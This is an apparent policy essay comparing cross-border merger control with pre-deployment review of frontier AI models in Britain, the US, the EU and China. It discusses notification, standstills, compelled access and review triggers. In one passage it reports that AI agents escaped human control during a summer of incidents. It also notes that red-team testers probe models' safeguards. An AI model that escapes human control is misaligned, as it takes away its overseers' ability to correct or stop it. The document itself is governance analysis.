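# Cross-border merger review as a model for coordinating frontier AI oversight

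## How several countries review one merger

In merger review, also called merger control, a public body called a competition authority examines whether a merger would harm competition. Each authority enforces competition law within its own jurisdiction. In the United States, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share the work. The European Commission reviews the larger deals that affect the European Union and leaves most smaller ones to the member states' authorities. The United Kingdom has the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). No world authority exists, although academics and policymakers proposed one for years.

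A merger between companies that sell in many countries goes through many reviews. García Pabón and Hogg (2024), in *Challenges and sources of divergence in cross-border merger review*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), count a deal as cross-border if the companies come from more than one jurisdiction, or if it affects markets in more than one, wherever the companies are based. Each authority looks at its own territory. For example, according to *Cross-Border Merger Control* (2011), a paper the US government submitted to an OECD forum, American law does not let the two antitrust agencies weigh effects that have no bearing on US commerce.

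Cross-border mergers made up 47% of the value of mergers worldwide and 36% of the number in 2017, according to OECD/ICN (2021), a joint report by the OECD and the International Competition Network. García Pabón and Hogg cite that report for the same percentages but give the year as 2020. The report also records a decline in 2018 and 2019. The number of countries with a competition law, and therefore of possible reviewers, rose from fewer than 20 in 1990 to about 140 in 2016.

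Not every competition law includes merger review, and nobody seems to have an exact count of the jurisdictions that have it. The United States' *International Cooperation on Merger cases as a tool for effective enforcement* (2015) cites an annual legal compilation, which it describes as incomplete, that listed 45 jurisdictions with merger control in 2003 and 77 in 2015. The 2011 US paper had already put the number above 100. By 2024, every OECD member except Luxembourg had merger control.

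### One deal, more than twenty reviews

In 2017 Linde, a German producer of industrial and medical gases, and its American competitor Praxair announced that they would combine under a new company. They operated in more than 100 jurisdictions and notified the merger to authorities in more than 20. García Pabón and Hogg use the case to illustrate cooperation between authorities. It also shows the stages of a review, because the authorities they notified included every main procedural type.

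After the companies sign an agreement, their lawyers work out which countries' laws apply, usually from the size of the deal or the companies' turnover in each place. Where the deal meets a country's test, the companies notify the authority there by submitting a form that describes their businesses and the markets they sell in, along with supporting documents. The EU requires notification above certain turnover thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures* page. In the United States, the buyer and the seller usually both file with both federal antitrust agencies, which then agree on which one will take the case.

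Notification in these two systems comes with a standstill, a legal bar on completing the merger until the review ends. The companies may plan their future together but must remain separate businesses. The United States had no general duty to notify before 1976. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026), companies closed their deals before the agencies could look at them, consumers were harmed during the long litigation, and separating the businesses afterwards was so costly that reformers compared it to "trying to unscramble an omelet". The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies above set thresholds to notify the agencies and wait before merging.

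Next comes a short first phase, which lasts 25 working days at the European Commission, usually 30 days in the United States, and 40 working days in Britain (CMA, *Merger Notice Template*, 2025). This phase sorts the harmless deals from the rest, and most deals go no further. The Commission resolves more than 90% of its cases in this phase, generally without asking for any change. According to *Merger Control 2026* (Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria, 2026), 3% of notified deals have gone on to a second phase, and another 2% were withdrawn before that point. Similarly, 92% of reported deals in the United States prompt no investigation, a figure that a federal court relied on in February 2026 when it struck down a longer filing form.

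An authority can move a case to the second phase without proof of harm. In Britain the threshold is a "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition (CMA, 2021). Companies can sometimes avoid the second phase by offering changes during the first. For example, the CMA announced that it could open an in-depth investigation of the $25 billion merger between the paint makers AkzoNobel and Axalta unless they offered fixes (Law360, *CMA Warns $25B AkzoNobel-Axalta Deal May Hit Competition*).

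In the second phase, officials demand internal documents and sales data, interview executives, question customers and rivals, and try to work out what the market would look like after the merger. In the United States, this phase starts with a "Second Request", and the companies cannot complete the merger until they have substantially complied with it and a further waiting period has passed. The Commission has 90 working days to decide, plus any extensions. Elliott and colleagues, who practise in the field, call the process "exceedingly burdensome".

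Analysis of the Linde and Praxair merger produced different results in different countries. Colombia treated all the relevant gas markets as national, while Canada and the United States defined some of them as local or regional. In some countries the two companies hardly competed because they made different gases, but in the United States the merger would have created monopolies in some products.

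At the end an authority can clear the merger, clear it with conditions, or prohibit it. A condition, which competition lawyers call a remedy, is a change or commitment that the authority requires before it allows the deal. It may be structural, such as the sale of a factory, or behavioural, such as a promise to keep supplying a rival. Many of the authorities that reviewed Linde/Praxair chose clearance with conditions, and the conditions were extensive:

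- For the Americas the companies offered a package of sales covering Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia and the United States.
- The authorities wanted a single buyer for that package, so that the buyer would be strong enough to put pressure on the merged company, and a single monitoring trustee to check that the companies carried out the sales.
- Chile had an additional worry about carbon dioxide that Praxair produced abroad, and the companies added a supply contract for the buyer.
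- In the United States the companies sold assets in nine gas product markets to four buyers, one of them the buyer of the Americas package.

Companies can close a merger once every authority whose law imposes a standstill has allowed it. In this case, review continued after closing because Argentina at that time reviewed mergers after completion. Its authority set out its objections in 2021 and issued its final decision, with its own conditions, in 2023, six years after the merger was announced.

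### Who can stop a merger

The European Commission decides for itself. If the companies propose no adequate remedy, it prohibits the merger, and they can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court and ultimately the Court of Justice. The CMA also decides for itself, but independent groups drawn from a panel take its second-phase decisions. The British government plans to replace this arrangement, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead further UK competition reforms to proceed under Competition Reform*. Menon (2026) reported in *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill* that the bill the government announced in May 2026 would give the CMA's own board a role in those decisions.

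In the United States, the DOJ or the FTC must ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction to stop a merger. Unless a court order prevents it, the companies may close the deal when the waiting period ends. For example, Edwards Lifesciences tried to buy JenaValve a day after acquiring JC Medical. The two targets were the only companies in the United States with a certain type of replacement heart valve in clinical trials. The FTC sued, and a court in Washington granted the injunction in January 2026 after a six-day hearing, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments*.

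A company that wants to overturn a prohibition by the European Commission has to sue, whereas the American agencies have to sue and persuade a judge to block a merger. The difference is somewhat smaller in practice, because the American agencies settle many of their concerns through consent agreements, and companies sometimes drop a deal once they learn that a challenge is likely, as the FTC notes.

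Regimes also differ in whether companies must notify regulators of a merger. In Britain, according to the CMA, notification is voluntary even for a merger that meets the legal criteria for an investigation. British law also imposes no automatic standstill. Companies may complete their deal unless the CMA opens a second-phase investigation or orders them to wait, according to the legal directory Legal 500, which describes the system as one of the few of its kind in the world. The CMA used such an order to temporarily bar BT from combining its operations with those of TalkTalk, a smaller broadband provider that BT was rescuing for £400 million, according to Law360's *BT, TalkTalk Ordered To Pause Merger Amid CMA Probe*.

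Under a voluntary regime, companies that don't notify a merger can still be investigated. The CMA has a duty to track mergers that nobody has told it about, and it can open a case on its own initiative. Singapore's authority, which also runs a voluntary regime, did this in 2018 after the ride-hailing company Grab took over Uber's business in Southeast Asia. The companies had completed the deal without notifying it. The authority found the merger anti-competitive, imposed conditions and penalised both companies. The American agencies can also challenge a completed merger, including one too small to require a filing, though they rarely do.

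An authority that reviews a merger late loses influence over it. García Pabón and Hogg point out that where notification is voluntary or comes after closing, an authority may first see the papers when other authorities have already negotiated the remedies and approved the deal, which leaves it less time to cooperate and puts it under more pressure to go along with their decision.

### Three legal tests

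The authorities also apply different legal tests, mainly of three types. Under the dominance test, a merger is anti-competitive if it creates or strengthens a dominant position in the market. Under the substantial lessening of competition (SLC) test, a merger is anti-competitive if it is likely to reduce competition substantially, whether or not any company becomes dominant. The significant impediment to effective competition (SIEC) test is a hybrid of the two, under which a merger is anti-competitive if it significantly impedes effective competition, in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position.

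Switzerland tests whether a merger would create or strengthen a dominant position, Britain whether it would substantially lessen competition, and the European Union whether it would significantly impede effective competition. The United States belongs with Britain, because the Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect may be "substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly".

The choice of test matters most when a merger leaves no single company dominant. If the second and third largest suppliers in a market merge and are still smaller than the leader, a strict dominance test gives authorities little basis to object. Yet customers have lost an alternative, and the two big companies that remain may find it easier to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, which competition economists call coordinated effects. García Pabón and Hogg cite a study of Swiss merger decisions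 that found some cases of this kind would have been decided differently under either of the other two tests. Over the past 20 years most authorities have moved away from relying on dominance alone, so this source of disagreement is shrinking but remains.

### The cooperation framework

Countries began cooperating on competition cases to limit disputes. From the 1940s, American courts applied US competition law to conduct abroad that had a direct and intended effect in the United States. Some foreign governments objected because they permitted or even encouraged that conduct. In 1967 the OECD adopted its first recommendation on cooperation, which gave competition authorities a way to consult one another when a case in one country could affect another. The current version, adopted in 2014, is not binding and covers the coordination of parallel investigations, the exchange of information and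 the notification of cases that affect another country's interests.

Alongside it, the United States signed agreements with individual partners. The most important for large mergers has been the 1991 agreement with what was then the European Communities. According to the US-EU Merger Working Group's *Best Practices on Cooperation in Merger Investigations*, transatlantic cooperation rests primarily on this agreement, and one of its principal purposes is to avoid conflict in enforcement. To that end, the *Best Practices* recommend that the two case teams talk at key stages of the review, such as before the US agency issues a Second Request, before the European Commission opens a second phase, and when negotiations over remedies begin. The teams still need the companies' consent, called a waiver, to exchange confidential business information.

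The International Competition Network (ICN) dates from 2001, when the European Commission prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell after the DOJ had agreed to allow it on limited conditions. García Pabón and Hogg think that disagreements like this one partly inspired the network. Its members, 132 of them by 2015, are competition authorities rather than states. They write practical material for one another: recommended practices, guidance for case handlers, a model waiver and a list of contacts at each authority.

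None of these instruments moves a decision from one authority to another, and the *Best Practices* state that the agencies keep their full discretion. The instruments get case teams talking while their views can still change. For example, Colombia's authority told the OECD and ICN that in Linde/Praxair, its exchanges with the FTC, Chile and the European Commission had cleared up doubts about how far each gas market extended. The American government reported in 2011 that there had been few real conflicts with foreign authorities when both reviewed the same merger. The government was describing its own record, but García Pabón and Hogg also find that conflicting outcomes are rare.

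### Why compare mergers with AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability. In pre-deployment review, a body outside the developer examines a model before its release. American, British, European and other bodies now want to examine the same frontier models before or soon after release, which puts a developer in something like the position of Linde and Praxair in 2017. A company's plan affects many countries, and several public bodies want to review it, each under its own law and timetable, using material the company would rather not have shared. A release can also be hard to undo, like a completed merger, because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have downloaded copies. The parallel is an inference, because competition authorities designed their procedures for mergers, and the differences between a merger and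 a model release may matter more than the similarities.

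## Who examines a frontier model before release

A competition authority may be able to require companies to notify it of a merger and wait for its decision, compel evidence, and block the deal. As of December 2026, the bodies that examine frontier models have far fewer of these powers. No American or British testing body can make a developer hand over a new model or delay a release. The European Commission can demand documents and access, but developers don't have to wait for its approval. China's system is the closest to merger control because companies must register a public AI service before launch, although officials mainly check the content it produces.

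### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023. Its researchers test models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, and try to get around the models' safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It adds that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations.

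AISI can do all of this only with developers' consent. A developer has no duty to tell it about a new model or to wait for its results, and AISI cannot compel access or stop a release. Parliament would have to legislate to change that. Developers' consent has already proved unreliable. In September 2026, AISI lost its early access for 17 days after the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it. Anthropic also gave AISI no access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026).

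Notifying the CMA of a merger is also voluntary in Britain, but companies have a reason to do it because the CMA can investigate anyway and demand documents under threat of a penalty. A developer that avoids AISI risks its reputation and its relations with the government, but faces no legal consequences.

### The American centre and the cyber tests

The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and its name changed because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." Like AISI, it works by agreement with developers and cannot compel them.

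CAISSI is also weak as an organisation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think working closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

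A separate arrangement covers hacking. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and officials finished the voluntary testing framework that it called for by the August deadline, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported. The order set out a procedure with several steps:

1. Agencies including the Treasury, the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) maintain a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
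2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
4. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

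IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* adds that access comes with requirements on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider leaks. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so they would not show, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The 30 days match the usual first waiting period in American merger review, but the government cannot extend them as it can with a Second Request in a merger, and the developer may release the model on schedule whatever the tests find. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, quotes a clause saying the order cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

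Trump rejected a stronger draft of the order on 21 May because he thought it "could dull America's edge on AI technology", according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. That draft included a 90-day review, which The Next Web describes as mandatory. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, mentions only a "previously contemplated 90-day review period", so it is uncertain whether participation would have been mandatory.

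Commentators also dispute how voluntary the final version is. Lawyers writing for Mondaq expect participation to be "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that refuses may attract national security scrutiny and damage its reputation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, go further and describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, a requirement for approval before release. The order contains no such requirement, but the interruption of AISI's access in September suggests that American developers find it hard to refuse a White House request even when it isn't legally binding.

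Outsiders can hardly settle the question, since most of the framework is secret. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, obtained 132 pages through a records request and a lawsuit. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) considers this a very partial disclosure. The secrecy matters for developers too. Merger law gives companies some protection along with their duties, which a developer under informal pressure does not have. The merger authority has deadlines, applies a published legal test and may have to defend its decision in court.

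The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also criticises the design for having the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. It proposes bringing in research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision with federal agencies. Combining roles is not unusual, since the European Commission both investigates and decides its own merger cases. But the Commission gives reasons, which companies can challenge in the EU's courts. A developer would have little basis for challenging the NSA director's decision, because the threshold is classified.

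### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and at first had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

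These commitments do not make a release depend on the auditor's findings, and they set no deadline for the audit. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

The auditors' independence is another weak point. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Monitoring trustees play a similar role in merger control. In EU cases, the merging companies propose and pay the trustee, but the Commission must approve the appointment and receives the trustee's reports. An accord auditor could be closer to a monitoring trustee if a public body had to approve the auditor's appointment.

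### State laws

American developers' legal duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the day it deploys the model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

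New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

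In merger terms, these states require disclosure without review. California receives information about a model, but no official has to examine it before release, and the law does not let the state hold the model back. A developer can comply by publishing its report on launch day.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It exercises them through its AI Office.

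The Act does require a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for "systemic risk", or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model has reached the threshold if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Unlike a merger filing, this notice concerns the existence of a powerful model and starts no review period. The developer has no duty to wait for a reply before release.

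Three articles of the Act contain the Commission's main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over documentation and other information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
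- Under Article 93, it can request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A developer that ignores a request under Article 93, or refuses access for an evaluation, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice.

Article 93 also closely resembles merger control in its use of commitments. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Companies in an EU merger case make similar offers, which the Commission turns into conditions. But merging companies have a weaker bargaining position, because the law forbids them to complete their deal while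 they negotiate, and delay costs them money. An AI developer can keep selling its model during the dialogue unless the Commission restricts it.

In practice, much of the enforcement relies on the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Following the Code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show this by other means. Signatories adopt a written safety framework and decide before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable under it. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. They give the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market, but in some circumstances can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, so the Office may not receive the evidence until the day of release or later.

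Martino Lena argues that access alone will not solve the AI Office's problem, because the Code lets developers define many of the criteria they are judged by. For example, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model refused a dangerous request in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice was cautious and OpenAI disclosed it, but another developer could count refusals as failures, which would make its model appear less capable. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of where developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare them.

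Competition authorities are better placed than those who examine frontier models. Merging companies argue about how to define a market, but the authority decides, using a legal test that the companies did not write.

### China's registration system

China's rules are older than the AI Act's. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs the system. Regulators can inspect a service, and the provider must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service.

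The answers to all four questions are therefore close to yes. Companies have to register, and in practice they do so before launch. However, the assessment covers different risks from those that AISI and CAISI study, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass. A technical standard published in 2024 calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering risks such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and violations of others' rights. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions.

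The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a powerful model used only internally falls outside the registration system. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the Chinese authorities do not review those models for a domestic launch. The kind of overlapping review seen in cross-border mergers occurs mostly among American, British and EU bodies.

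### Which merger powers are missing

The table compares merger control with the arrangements for AI models as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Must the company notify? | Must it wait? | Can the body compel access or evidence? | Can it block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger control | Yes, above set thresholds | Yes | Yes | Only through a court |
| EU merger control | Yes, above set thresholds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
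| UK merger control | No | Only in a second phase or if the CMA orders it | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No |
| US CAISSI and cyber tests | No | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No; companies hire their own auditors | No |
| California | No, but it must publish a report by deployment | No | Limited to required reports | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold | No | Yes | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but gives no prior approval |
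| China's registration system | Yes, for certain public services | Yes, in practice | Yes | Yes |

No Western arrangement for AI models includes a standstill, and this may be the most important gap for coordination. In merger review, a standstill bars the companies from closing the deal while authorities examine it. This gives authorities in different countries time to talk to one another and gives the companies a reason to help them agree. Without a standstill, a developer can release a model while its examiners are still comparing findings.

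The American and British bodies also cannot compel access, so they can examine only what the developer gives them, for as long as it agrees. A competition authority, by contrast, can demand an important document that it suspects a company of holding back.

Western developers also cannot get a clearance for a frontier model, because no Western body issues one. Merging companies value clearance from the European Commission because they then know that they may go ahead, and under what conditions. A developer that cooperates fully with AISI gets useful technical findings, but no assurance that the European Commission, or even another part of the British government, will not object later.

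### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would fill some of these gaps. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and give the government power to block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most closely resembles EU merger control, because a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than officials, would test the model.

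The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and is the only one of the three proposals with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including deployment within the company itself. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. That power would go beyond American merger control, in which the antitrust agencies have to persuade a judge to block a deal. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models grow in capability, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and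 colleagues, who favour the bill, call this delay its biggest problem.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original bill in July 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes uniform national standards as one of the original's aims, to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The revised version, like the other two proposals, would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

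If state laws stay in place, a developer could satisfy the federal regulator and still break California law. Similarly, in American merger control, state attorneys general can already sue to stop a merger that the federal agencies have allowed.

### Compulsory approval or voluntary testing

Supporters of compulsory review point out that a voluntary system covers only what companies allow. A coalition letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), made this argument in September 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human control. The signatories say that companies have not been fully open about such incidents involving unreleased models. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They also want models examined more before they are deployed, whether to the public or inside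 the company.

The American experience with completed mergers before 1976 supports part of this argument, and a downloaded model is even harder to take back than a merger is to undo. The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it. A power like Article 93 might then be enough to limit the damage, if officials notice the danger in time.

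The case for voluntary testing is partly about competition between countries. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, attributes American leadership in AI in part to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order does not measure how much a review would slow developers down, and a 30-day wait would presumably delay them much less than an open-ended one. In a statement that TechTarget quotes, Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's phased approach for the more practical reason that it puts critical infrastructure and the repair of vulnerabilities first. If a model is good at finding security flaws, the companies that run power grids or hospitals benefit from having it before attackers do, and a long review could delay their access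 too.

A harder problem for compulsory approval is choosing the test a regulator would apply. The American Enterprise Institute prefers mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Martino Lena wants tougher scrutiny, but also thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards now. Competition authorities can decide whether a merger would substantially lessen competition because courts and economists have spent decades working out what that means. There is no comparable agreement on how much risk makes a model unfit for release. An approval system could start with a rough standard and refine it through cases, as merger control did, but the early decisions would be unpredictable and easy to dispute.

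Critics already worry about White House influence over CAISSI, which can only publish or withhold findings. If it could also block a release, a government could use it to favour one company or punish another. This is more a reason to design compulsory powers carefully than to avoid them altogether, because informal pressure carries the same risk and leaves less for a court to examine.

British merger control suggests an intermediate arrangement. Developers could release most models without approval, but an authority could call in a model, demand access and order a pause while it investigated. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act already give the EU some of these powers. Giving them to AISI would require an Act of Parliament and might make developers less open with the institute. They may speak more freely to researchers who cannot punish them, and competition lawyers tend not to volunteer documents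 to the CMA.

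## The event that triggers a review

Merger law ties review to an event, so that companies know whether they must file and an authority knows when its 25 or 30 days for review begin. According to *AI and EU Merger Control*, an overview by the law firm WilmerHale, EU rules cover a deal if it gives one company lasting control over another and the companies reach certain revenue thresholds. Companies that close such a deal without filing and waiting for clearance risk a fine of up to 10% of annual revenue.

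A change of control is a useful trigger because it alters who makes a company's decisions, and it usually has a date because somebody signs a contract. The revenue thresholds spare officials from reading about thousands of small deals. But neither test measures harm to competition, so a harmful deal can fall outside the law.

### Illumina and Grail

In September 2020 Illumina, an American genetic analysis company, announced that it would buy Grail, which develops blood tests to detect cancer early. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), Grail had no turnover in the EU or anywhere else. The deal therefore fell below the EU's thresholds and all the national ones, and the companies did not notify it in Europe.

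The Commission learned of the deal from a complaint. Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets member states ask the Commission to examine a deal that falls below the EU thresholds if it affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The Commission invited such requests, and France made one, which Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined.

Illumina maintained that the Commission had no jurisdiction and completed the purchase before the review ended. The Commission fined it a record €432 million, the maximum possible, and ordered it to unwind the deal, as Legal Dive reported. The EU's General Court upheld the Commission's jurisdiction in 2022. In September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that national authorities cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they have no power to review it themselves. Illumina no longer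 had to pay the fine, but it had already unwound the deal in June, according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2024).

The Court of Justice rejected the General Court's reading of the Merger Regulation as containing a "corrective mechanism" that could catch any deal with significant effects on competition. It held that companies must be able to determine easily whether a deal needs examination and, if so, by which authority and under which procedure. After this ruling, a government that wants to review deals like Illumina's has to write a rule that covers them. Austria and Germany have thresholds based on deal value, which can catch the purchase of an expensive company with little revenue. Italy, Denmark and several other countries let their authorities "call in" a deal below the thresholds if they fear it will harm competition.

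### AI deals that stop short of control

Large technology companies have gained influence over AI developers without buying them. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, counts eight such deals that authorities in four jurisdictions have examined since late 2023. The authorities found that nearly all of them fell outside merger law.

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how this can happen. British merger law applies when one company gains "material influence" over another, a lower bar than control. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. But as WilmerHale explains, OpenAI was not selling any products in Britain when Microsoft gained that influence, so the law did not apply. The partnership later grew, and a move from material influence to control would have counted as a new event.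 The CMA decided that this had not happened, partly because OpenAI had found other investors and other suppliers of computing power. In October 2025, after the CMA's decision, Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

Microsoft hired key staff from Inflection, a smaller AI developer, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology. The Commission considered this a lasting change of control, but Inflection's revenue was below the EU and national thresholds. Seven member states had requested a referral under Article 22, but authorities withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling. Germany's deal-value threshold did not apply because Inflection's chatbot had too few German users. The CMA reviewed and cleared the deal, while Brazil's authority ordered a review under a discretionary power.

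Vaithyanathan notes that advisory firms increasingly describe the structure of a deal as a way to manage merger-control risk. This suggests that companies plan around a trigger once they know what it is. It doesn't prove that Microsoft chose either structure to avoid review, since a partnership can have ordinary commercial reasons. A broader test would be harder to avoid, but would also catch ordinary investments.

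### Five possible events for a model

The systemic-risk threshold in the EU's AI Act works somewhat like a turnover threshold in merger review. It is set at 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations, performed during training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can argue that its model is less capable than this figure suggests, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Act thus expressly gives the Commission a power that it turned out to lack for mergers. The threshold only determines which models an authority should examine, and the authority also needs to know when to examine them.

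The end of training is hard to date, because developers keep training a model while their staff work with it. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that it deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training. This weakens the case for a review at the end of training, which is that the model's capabilities exist by then and, in principle, nobody has used them yet. The start of a large training run is easier to date. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal based on the American system for certifying aircraft, would require a regulator's authorisation at that point. The developer and the regulator would agree on tests during training, and the model would have to pass them before deployment. However, the start of training suits a notification better than a decision, because there is no finished model to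 test.

First internal use is when a model starts to do real work, such as writing the company's code. This can happen long before the public sees the model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking capabilities, for at least six weeks before announcing it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

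A developer may next release the model to a few chosen partners. The American cyber-testing order uses this release as its trigger and gives the government up to 30 days beforehand for testing. The release is fairly easy to date, and the partners can confirm it. But the rule would have to exempt access for outside testers, because otherwise they could not receive the model until the review was over. An authority would also need to limit the number of partners, because a developer could sign up so many that the release was effectively general.

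General release is the hardest event to hide, but using it as the trigger leaves no time for a review beforehand unless the developer has to give notice. Release dates may also differ between countries. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which analyses 375 releases by four American developers, notes that these developers have sometimes released models later in the EU and Britain, or not at all. If each authority started its review when the model was released in its own territory, two reviews of the same model could begin months apart.

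Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is practically irreversible, so any review should finish beforehand. But using publication as the trigger for review would exclude every model whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access through its own servers.

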